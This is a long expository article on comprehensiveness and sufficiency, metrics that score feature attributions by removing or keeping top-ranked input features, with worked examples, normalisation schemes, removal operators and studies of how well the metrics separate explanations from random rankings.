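# Comprehensiveness and sufficiency: what these feature-attribution metrics measure, and whether explanations should be optimised for them

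## Feature attributions and the problem of checking them

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two metrics for judging feature attributions, which explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each feature of the input (a word, an image patch, a table column) contributed to it. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked features are removed, and a large fall counts as good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept, and a small fall counts as good. Researchers mostly use the pair to compare methods of producing attributions, and Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call them by far the most widely used metrics of their kind. Anyone who can run the model can compute both scores, so a computer can also search for the attribution that scores best. It is much less obvious whether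 explanations should be optimised in this way.

Take a sentiment classifier, a model that reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. Give it a sentence that Zhou and Shah use as an example, "This movie is truly innovative although slightly cursory", and suppose that it outputs 0.9. A feature attribution of that prediction could look like this, with made-up numbers:

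| This | movie | is | truly | innovative | although | slightly | cursory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.51 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.22 |

A positive score means that the word pushed the prediction towards "positive", and a negative score means that it pushed the prediction away. Sorting the words by score gives a ranking with "innovative" at the top. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on this ranking, not on how far apart the scores are.

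Attributions are useful because they can show when an accurate model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that labelled newsgroup posts "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The attributions put heavy weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its held-out accuracy did not reveal.

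### Five explainers

An explainer is a procedure that produces a feature attribution. Five explainers often appear in work on these metrics, and they are based on different ideas of what a contribution is.

The gradient explainer measures how steeply the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw a saliency map, a picture of which areas of an image bear on a given class. Words can't be changed very slightly, so for text the explainer takes the gradient with respect to the word's embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent it) and scores the word by that gradient's length. Because a length is never negative, these scores don't distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it.

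Gradients can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image or an all-zero embedding, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

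$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. It averages ½ over a distance of 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

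Occlusion is a simpler method that removes one feature, leaves the others in place, and uses the change in the output as that feature's score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering portions of an image. The method handles redundant features poorly. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", another of Zhou and Shah's sentences, deleting any one adjective leaves two others that support the prediction, so all three can get low scores.

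LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of the input with random words removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can use. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. LIME needs no access to the original model's internals, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if that model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear fit.

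*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each feature by how much the expected prediction changes when that feature is revealed. This change depends on which features have already been revealed, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The resulting scores are Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff among players. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP estimates the average. One of its estimators fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the copies differently.

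### Why faithfulness has no answer key

These explainers often disagree about the same prediction, and picking the attribution that makes the most sense is not a reliable way to decide which to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An attribution that highlights "Posting" as a sign of atheism is implausible, but it was apparently faithful to the newsgroup classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might take a convincing explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

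Plausibility is fairly easy to evaluate, because one can ask people or compare the attribution with passages that people have marked as evidence. Faithfulness can't be checked this way, because the correct answer would be a description of what the model relied on, which the explanation itself is supposed to supply. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if human judges understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, nobody would need the explanations. They also rule out human-provided labels, because these record what a model ought to use. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a classifier labels a photograph "car" partly because it shows a road. An attribution that highlights the road is correct, but it scores lower if the test is overlap with a box that a person drew around the car.

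Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing faithfulness by checking whether explanations help people do their work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve because those highlights correlate with correct outputs. The system would be useful even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

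Sundararajan and colleagues avoided empirical tests because every one they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the explainer and artefacts of altering the input. They instead wrote down axioms that a good attribution should satisfy and derived integrated gradients from them. The axioms rule out some methods but still leave a choice. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, since the output stays at zero until both numbers have risen. Both methods satisfy the axioms if one allows averaging over several paths, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

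Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should not be treated as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and for any explainer a determined critic will find some input on which it fails. They call for judging faithfulness by degree, so that people can tell whether an explainer is good enough for a given model, task or kind of input, and this requires a numerical score.

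### Testing an attribution by removing features

Attributions are usually scored by testing what they imply about the model's behaviour. If "innovative" mattered most to the prediction, changing or deleting it should move the prediction a lot, and deleting "This" should hardly move it. The test uses the model itself and requires no human judgement about the review.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the principle to the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. They say they do not necessarily endorse this assumption. The review with three adjectives does not satisfy the independence condition. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency reduce the problem because they remove or keep several features together.

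These metrics grew out of a method for training classifiers. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to classify film reviews more accurately. An annotator highlighted the phrases that justified the verdict in each of 1,800 reviews, between eight and nine per review on average. For every highlighted phrase, the researchers made a "contrast example", a copy of the review without that phrase, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. In the later metrics, the explainer chooses the words instead of a person, and the evaluator leaves the model unchanged and measures how much its confidence falls.

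In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested attributions for image classifiers by removing parts of each image in steps. They divided each image into squares of nine by nine pixels, ranked the squares by attribution and overwrote them with random pixel values, starting with the most relevant. After each step they recorded the classifier's score. A good ranking makes the score drop early, so they measured quality by the area between the original score and the curve of recorded scores. They overwrote 100 squares per image, about 16% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

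Layer-wise relevance propagation did best. This explainer passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and one of the co-authors had helped to devise it. Samek and colleagues maintain that the test does not favour it, since the method's design and the test rest on separate assumptions. Gradient heatmaps did badly, and on one dataset they did worse than a random ordering of the squares, a kind of failure that a person looking at heatmaps could easily miss.

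The procedure is also called pixel-flipping. When *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) applied it to three explainers, integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop, but its curve then levelled off. An explainer's ranking can therefore depend on how much of the curve is counted.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran the test in both directions. Their deletion metric removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the probability of the predicted class, so a small area under the curve is good. Their insertion metric starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Deletion closely resembles comprehensiveness, and insertion closely resembles sufficiency. The paper also introduced its own explainer, RISE, which matched or beat its competitors. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware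 Regularizers* (2023) still describes the two metrics as widely used.

The standard reference for text is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Its scores for agreement with those markings measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, borrowing the contrast examples from Zaidan and colleagues and the two notions from a 2019 paper by Yu and others. They said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question and did not claim that their metrics were the best available.

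### If the metric stands for quality, why not maximise it?

Researchers usually build a new explainer on an idea of what importance means, score it on one or more removal metrics and report that it beats the alternatives. Zhou and Shah ask why researchers work this indirectly. If a higher score means a better explanation, researchers could define the explanation as whatever scores highest and have a computer search for it.

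An explainer can search directly for the ranking that scores best on a removal metric, because computing the metric requires only the model, the input and the ranking, and the explainer has access to all three. Zhou and Shah call this property solvability. It follows from the missing answer key, since a metric that cannot use the truth about the model can only use information the explainer already has. With most tests in machine learning, optimising for the score in this way would be impossible or cheating. A classifier's accuracy, for example, depends on correct labels that the classifier does not get to see.

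The standard worry about maximising such a metric is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Ribeiro and colleagues describe how a system that recommends articles can predict clicks more accurately by relying on features typical of clickbait, while the readers the company wants to keep drift away.

For attributions, Zhou and Shah describe three versions of this worry. The search might fit the quirks of one metric and do poorly on closely related ones. It might do poorly in cases set up so that researchers know what the model relies on. Or it might exploit the model by finding words whose removal happens to change the model's prediction in one half-deleted sentence, even though they had little to do with its prediction on the full review. The attribution would score highly for picking such words, just as it would for picking words the model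 did rely on.

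## How the two metrics are computed

In their simplest form, comprehensiveness and sufficiency score a set of features that an explainer has picked out for one prediction. Let $x$ be the full input, $R$ the chosen set, and $f$ the model's confidence when it receives only the features in the brackets. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

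where $x \setminus R$ is the input without the chosen features. Confidence means the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input. That class may be wrong, and the model may switch to another one after losing some words, but the evaluator keeps tracking the same probability.

Suppose the sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full film review, 0.60 for the review without "innovative", and 0.85 for "innovative" alone. The word then has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 (0.90 − 0.60) and a sufficiency of 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85).

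Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the predicted class became more probable when the words that supposedly supported it were removed, a result DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. A negative sufficiency is easier to explain, because the discarded words may have included evidence against the prediction. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency averaged −0.079.

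An explainer could do well on both metrics by choosing the whole input, because the model's confidence doesn't change when everything is kept and usually falls a lot when everything is removed. The scores are therefore informative only if the evaluator controls the size of $R$.

### From one set to a whole ranking

DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways of controlling the size. One is to count how many words people marked as evidence in each dataset, on average, and to take that many words from the top of the ranking. This makes the result depend on a single cut-off, so they also average over several:

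$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[f(x) - f(x \setminus R_k)\right]$$

Here $|B|$ is 5, the sets $R_1$ to $R_5$ contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and $R_0$ is empty. For sufficiency, $f(R_k)$ replaces $f(x \setminus R_k)$. This average is also called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

Because the values depend on the model, DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random rankings alongside those of the explainers. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. The two metrics sometimes conflict. On e-SNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another, DeYoung and colleagues also ranked words by their attention weights, which the network uses to combine them. This ranking scored better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081)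 but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

Later papers change the averaging in small ways. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) leaves out the $k=0$ term and divides by five. This changes the scores, but it can't change which of two rankings of the same text does better, since the omitted term is the same for both.

Zhou and Shah make a larger change by using every possible cut-off. If the input has $L$ features and $T_l$ is the set of the top $l$, then

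$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x \setminus T_l)\right], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(T_l)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is comprehensiveness and $\sigma$ is sufficiency. With the percentage cut-offs, the order of the words in the bottom half of the ranking has no effect on either score, and neither does the order of words between two neighbouring cut-offs. With every cut-off, the whole order can matter. The price is that the evaluator has to run the model about once per word instead of at most five times.

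The two averages can also differ considerably for the same ranking. For example, a model's confidence on a 100-word text might stay at 0.90 until the top ten words are all removed, then drop to 0.50 and stay there. Averaging over the five percentages gives a comprehensiveness of 0.24. Averaging over every cut-off gives 0.36, because 91 of the 101 reduced inputs lack all ten words. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were averaged in the same way.

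Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, drop the ranking and allow a separate set of features at each size, so smaller sets need not lie inside larger ones. They keep at most 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words for sufficiency, and at least 95%, 90%, 80% or 50% for comprehensiveness.

A made-up review might contain both "fine" and "not bad". The best single word to keep may be "fine", while the best pair may be "not" and "bad", which support the prediction only together. A ranking can't produce both choices, because its top two words must include its top word. Choosing words separately for each set size allows both, so the best possible score is at least as good as with a ranking. But the explanation then doesn't rank the words by importance, and a word may be in the best 5% but not the best 10%.

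### A worked example with three words

In a hypothetical example, a text consists of the words "great" (g), "superb" (s) and "plot" (p). Whether or not p is present, the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.95 with both g and s, 0.90 with exactly one of them, and 0.50 with neither. The table applies Zhou and Shah's formulas to the ranking g, s, p.

| Top words | Confidence without them | Fall | Confidence with only them | Fall |
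|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| g | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| g, s | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| g, s, p | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |

The falls for removal add up to 0.95, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 / 4 = 0.2375. The falls for keeping add up to 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.50 / 4 = 0.125.

Removing g alone barely affects the model, because s does nearly the same work. A ranking that places p between them delays the removal of the second adjective and so does worse. Under g, p, s, the second removal leaves s in the text and confidence stays at 0.90, so comprehensiveness drops to 0.1375. Sufficiency rises to 0.1375, since adding p to g does not help the model. There are six possible rankings:

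| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, s, p and s, g, p | 0.2375 | 0.125 | 0.1125 |
| g, p, s and s, p, g | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0 |
| p, g, s and p, s, g | 0.125 | 0.2375 | −0.1125 |

The tie at the top is reasonable, as the model treats "great" and "superb" alike. It also means there may be no single best ranking. An explainer that puts "great" first and one that puts "superb" first can both get the best possible score while giving a reader different answers about which word mattered most.

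### Subtracting one score from the other

A search needs a single number to maximise, so Zhou and Shah use the comp-suff difference, $\Delta = \kappa - \sigma$. Writing out the two averages shows that $f(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign at every cut-off, so it cancels:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(T_l) - f(x \setminus T_l)\right]$$

So the difference is the average gap between the model's confidence with only the top features and its confidence without them. For the ranking g, s, p, the gap is 0 at one word, because g alone gives 0.90 and so do s and p together. At two words the gap is 0.45, because g and s together give 0.95 and p alone gives 0.50.

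The gaps at the two ends cancel as well. With no top words the gap is $f(\emptyset) - f(x)$, where $\emptyset$ is the empty input, and with all of them it is $f(x) - f(\emptyset)$. That leaves $L-1$ gaps. None can exceed 1, because confidences lie between 0 and 1, so

$$\Delta \le \frac{L-1}{L+1}$$

The limit is 0.5 for three words and 0.9 for 19 words, the average sentence length in Zhou and Shah's experiments. A model reaches it only if its confidence is full when one particular word is present and zero when that word is absent. In the worked example the best ranking gets 0.1125, far below 0.5, because the two adjectives can replace each other and confidence never falls below 0.50. No better explanation of this model exists, so a low difference does not by itself indicate a poor explanation.

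Keeping the top $l$ words is the same as removing all the others, so when the average runs over every cut-off, the sufficiency of a ranking equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency this way. Reversing a ranking therefore flips the sign of $\Delta$, and the average of $\Delta$ over all possible rankings is exactly zero. This gives $\Delta$ a natural zero point that neither metric has alone. Zhou and Shah's random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212, a difference of 0.006.

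The symmetry does not hold for DeYoung and colleagues' percentages, because their comprehensiveness average uses texts that keep at least half of their words, while their sufficiency average uses texts that keep at most half.

### Order without size

Both metrics use only the ranking of the attribution values. In the film review, the value for "innovative" could drop from 0.51 to 0.13 without changing either score, because it would still rank above "truly" at 0.12. Zhou and Shah call such metrics value-agnostic and note that an input of $L$ features can have at most $L!$ different scores, one for each ordering.

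A good score is therefore not evidence that one word mattered four times as much as another, although readers will naturally interpret the numbers that way. Applied to the three-word text, occlusion assigns 0.05 each to g and s and 0 to p. These attributions total 0.10, but removing g and s together lowers the model's output by 0.45. Occlusion badly understates the adjectives' contribution, but it ranks them first and so gets the best possible comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

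Evaluators also have to decide how to rank negative scores. In the same review, "cursory" had a score of −0.22. Sorting by signed score puts it last, while sorting by absolute value, as *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) does, puts it second. Removing "cursory" early will probably raise the model's confidence in "positive" and so lower comprehensiveness, even though the attribution correctly identified the word as evidence against the prediction. Signed order is therefore better for scores that measure support for the predicted class.

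Some versions of the metrics use the sizes of the attribution scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) replaces complete removal with partial removal. The evaluator disturbs each word in proportion to its attribution score, so changing a score from 0.51 to 0.13 would change the result. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses these "soft" metrics beside the usual ones and divides each metric's score by that of a random baseline, so values above 1 are better than random.

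### Comparing scores between models

A model with an initial confidence of 0.55 can't lose as much confidence as one that starts at 0.99, and some models remain confident even when the input is empty. Raw scores therefore depend on these differences as well as on the quality of the explanation.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, encountered this when they tested whether the words that people mark as evidence do well on the two metrics. One of their examples is a Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", which a classifier correctly labelled as containing no personal attack. The annotators had no attack to mark, so they marked no words. Keeping none of the words lowered the model's confidence by only 0.029, an excellent sufficiency score, because the model predicted "no attack" by default.

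Carton and colleagues print this score as 0.971, because they subtract the fall from 1 so that higher is better. They also count a negative fall as zero. To correct for the model's default, they measure what they call the null difference, which is how much confidence the model loses when it gets the empty input:

$$\text{null difference} = \max(0,\; f(x) - f(\emptyset))$$

With DeYoung and colleagues' sign for sufficiency, the correction amounts to dividing both falls by the null difference and limiting each result to the range from 0 to 1. The harmless comment's sufficiency then becomes 0.029 / 0.029 = 1, the worst possible value. In the three-word example, the null difference is 0.45. The set of g and s has a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 and a normalised sufficiency of 0, while g alone has 0.11 on both. The correction is undefined when the model is just as confident about an empty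 input, because the null difference is then zero.

The correction changed some of Carton and colleagues' conclusions. On FEVER, where a model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, the marked words had looked much more comprehensive for "refutes" than for "supports". Most of that gap disappeared after normalisation, which suggests the model's leaning towards "supports" had caused it. Similar gaps on film reviews and MultiRC remained, so the models' default answers can't explain them.

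Dividing by the null difference does not correct for how many features a model uses. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features that each equal 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

The correct attributions are the coefficients. Both models output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one, so their null differences are equal. But the correct attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$, and a sufficiency of 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. (Edin and colleagues divide by $L$ instead of $L+1$.) Both scores are better for $f_2$ because it depends mostly on one feature.

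Interactions between features also affect the highest possible comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs only one feature of each pair with a model that needs both. The maximum is 0.6 for the first and 0.925 for the second, because removing one feature of a redundant pair has no effect.

Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest averages that any ranking could get on the same model and input:

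$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

On short texts they find the two limits by trying every ranking. On longer texts they estimate the limits with a beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. Both linear models then get perfect scores of 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

The limits vary a lot. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared raw scores across models, some to argue that a training method made models easier to explain.

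Normalising mostly affects comparisons between models. Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight explainers and measured how far the rankings before and after normalisation agreed, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings. On longer Yelp reviews, the correlation for explainers was 0.97 on both metrics, while for models it was 0.87 on comprehensiveness and 0.47 on sufficiency. On news articles, the correlation for models on comprehensiveness was 0.25. The pattern was reversed for sufficiency on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, where the correlation was 1.0 for models and 0.86 for explainers.

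The ranking of explainers is stable because, on a single text, normalisation subtracts the same constant from every explainer's score and divides by another, which can't change their order. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because texts with a narrow range of possible scores gain weight. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising except when ranking explainers on one model.

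### Use on current language models

Researchers still use both metrics to compare explainers on much larger models. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose GIM, a gradient-based explainer that changes how gradients flow back through the network so that features which can replace each other do not all appear unimportant. They tested it on seven models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with one to nine billion parameters, and on six datasets with average text lengths from 78 to 1,184 tokens (words or pieces of words).

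The tokens in each text were replaced one after another with a blank, from the top of the ranking for comprehensiveness and from the bottom for sufficiency. The average fall in the model's output was then divided by the original output. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, with a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model, GIM scored 0.72 for comprehensiveness and 0.10 for sufficiency, against 0.52 and 0.34 for integrated gradients. GIM had the best scores in most combinations of model and dataset, though AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, beat it in several.

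Comparing explainers on the same model avoids most of the trouble with raw scores. On the same questions, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of zero on the smaller Qwen model, while GIM scored 0.68. GIM's score shows that the model's confidence could be reduced, so the zero was due to integrated gradients' ranking.

Dividing by the original output gives a third kind of normalised score. The next table shows all three scores for the two rankings from the worked example, computed from the averages over every cut-off. Each cell lists comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

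| Treatment of the score | g, s, p | g, p, s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.24, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| divided by original confidence (0.95) | 0.25, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| divided by null difference (0.45) | 0.53, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.31 |
| placed between lowest and highest | 1, 0 | 0.11, 0.11 |

Only the last treatment shows that g, s, p cannot be improved. The others preserve the order of the two rankings but do not show how much improvement is still possible.

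The output that an evaluator tracks doesn't have to be a probability. One weakened version of GIM had a sufficiency of 1.10, meaning that the output fell by more than its original value, to below zero. Probabilities can't be negative, but logits, the unbounded scores that a model converts into probabilities, can be, and the paper uses them elsewhere. The limit of $(L-1)/(L+1)$ does not apply to scores computed from logits.

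### Telling explanations from random rankings

None of these definitions establishes that a higher score means a more faithful explanation. Chan and colleagues looked for evidence of this link after noticing that faithfulness metrics contradict each other. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", they ranked four explainers by sufficiency and LIME came last, but it came first when they ranked the same explainers by how many words they had to remove before the predicted label changed.

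They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $u$ scores better than $v$ on metric $F$. Nobody can observe which explanation is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues built pairs in which the answer seemed clear. One explanation in each pair came from an explainer such as LIME, occlusion or integrated gradients, and the other gave every word a random score. They prove that if the random explanation is the more faithful one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it.

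They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). The table gives the average diagnosticity over the datasets and the average number of times the evaluator must run the model.

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does confidence rise steadily as words return, least important first? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
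| Correlation between each word's score and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does removing the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency on this basis. The case for them rests more on their low computational requirements than on their accuracy, since monotonicity scores within a few points of both and beats them on some datasets. The very low figure in the last row is mostly due to ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

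A diagnosticity of about 75% means that the random scores did at least as well as the explainer in about a quarter of the pairs. The metric may be wrong in some of these pairs. In others, the explainer may have done badly, or the random ranking may have been as good by luck. In the three-word example, even the best ranking would beat a random one only two times in three, because two of the six possible rankings tie for first place.

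The study shows that the metrics can usually separate explanations that use some information about the model from explanations that use none. It does not establish whether the higher-scoring of two explanations is more faithful when both easily beat random rankings, although an explainer that searches for the best score assumes that it is.

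## How removing features affects the score

Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires the model's confidence on an input with features missing, but most models can't accept an incomplete input. A text classifier treats whatever words it gets as the whole text, and an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. The evaluator therefore has to choose a removal operator, a rule for taking features out. This choice can change the scores greatly, even though the formulas stay the same.

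### Removal operators for text

Hase and colleagues compare five operators for text. The table shows what each does when an evaluator removes "innovative" from the film review.

| Operator | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "This movie is truly although slightly cursory", a text that is one word shorter |
| Mask token | The sentence with a special placeholder where "innovative" stood |
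| Zero embedding | The sentence with a list of zeros instead of the word's embedding |
| Attention mask | A sentence of the original length, with a setting that stops the network from using the position of "innovative" |
| Marginalising | Several complete sentences with other words in the gap, such as "truly enjoyable although slightly cursory" |

If the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full review, 0.70 after deleting "innovative" and 0.55 after replacing it with the mask token, then the word's comprehensiveness is 0.20 with deletion and 0.35 with masking.

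BERT and similar models learned language by predicting words hidden behind the mask token, so the token is not entirely new to them. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that this training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the words, while the metrics may hide all of them. Fine-tuning, in which developers later train the model on a specific task, is also likely to erase what it learned about the token.

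Marginalising is the only one of the five that gives the model ordinary-looking sentences. A second model, such as BERT, proposes words $r$ to fill the gap and estimates how probable each one is. The evaluator then averages the classifier's predictions:

$$f(x \setminus R) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x \setminus R)\; f(x \text{ with } r \text{ in place of } R)$$

However, the fillers can restore the evidence the evaluator wanted to remove. The words "although slightly cursory" suggest that the missing word was praise, so most likely fillers are positive. Confidence would then hardly fall, even if the classifier had relied on "innovative".

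### The out-of-distribution objection

The other four operators produce texts unlike those the model was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) argues that this makes a drop in performance ambiguous, because the model may do worse either because it has lost information or because the input is unfamiliar.

Their solution was to remove the top-ranked features from the training data as well and train a new model on what was left. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed features must have carried information that the remaining ones did not. Madsen and colleagues list several problems with this test. It takes a lot of computation, leaks the correct label into the reduced data, and measures a different model from the one that needs explaining. The test can also mislead when features are redundant. If "great" and "superb"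 always occur together, removing "great" from every text leaves the new model just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly named "great" would look wrong.

Hase and colleagues don't think the ambiguity exists for a single trained model. If the evaluator replaces some features and the model's confidence falls, the replacement caused the fall. The question of what the model would have done if the reduced input had been familiar is about a different model, trained on different data. They therefore give a different reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs, based on what people take an explanation to mean.

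People expect a feature attribution to reflect what the model learned from data about each feature. They don't expect it to depend on the model designers' technical choices or on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. These factors matter much more on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data did little to determine the model's output. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

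Their example is a BERT model fine-tuned on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the evaluator replaces the word with the mask token. The input is then always a lone mask token, so the evaluator compares every original prediction with the same number, the model's output for that token. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the model can't have learned this number from it.

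Suppose two such models differ only in their random seed and both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first outputs 0.50 for the mask token and the second 0.90, the comprehensiveness of "great" is 0.45 for the first and 0.05 for the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

One could reply that each score correctly describes how its model behaves. Hase and colleagues would agree, since they object to how people will interpret the score. Their distinction is also a matter of degree. They acknowledge that random seeds affect predictions on ordinary inputs too, though there the training data limit how much two models can differ.

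### Which operator disturbs a text classifier least

Hase and colleagues tested which operator produces the least unfamiliar inputs. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, with ten random seeds each. They used SNLI and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With each operator, they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every operator removed the same tokens, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to the operators.

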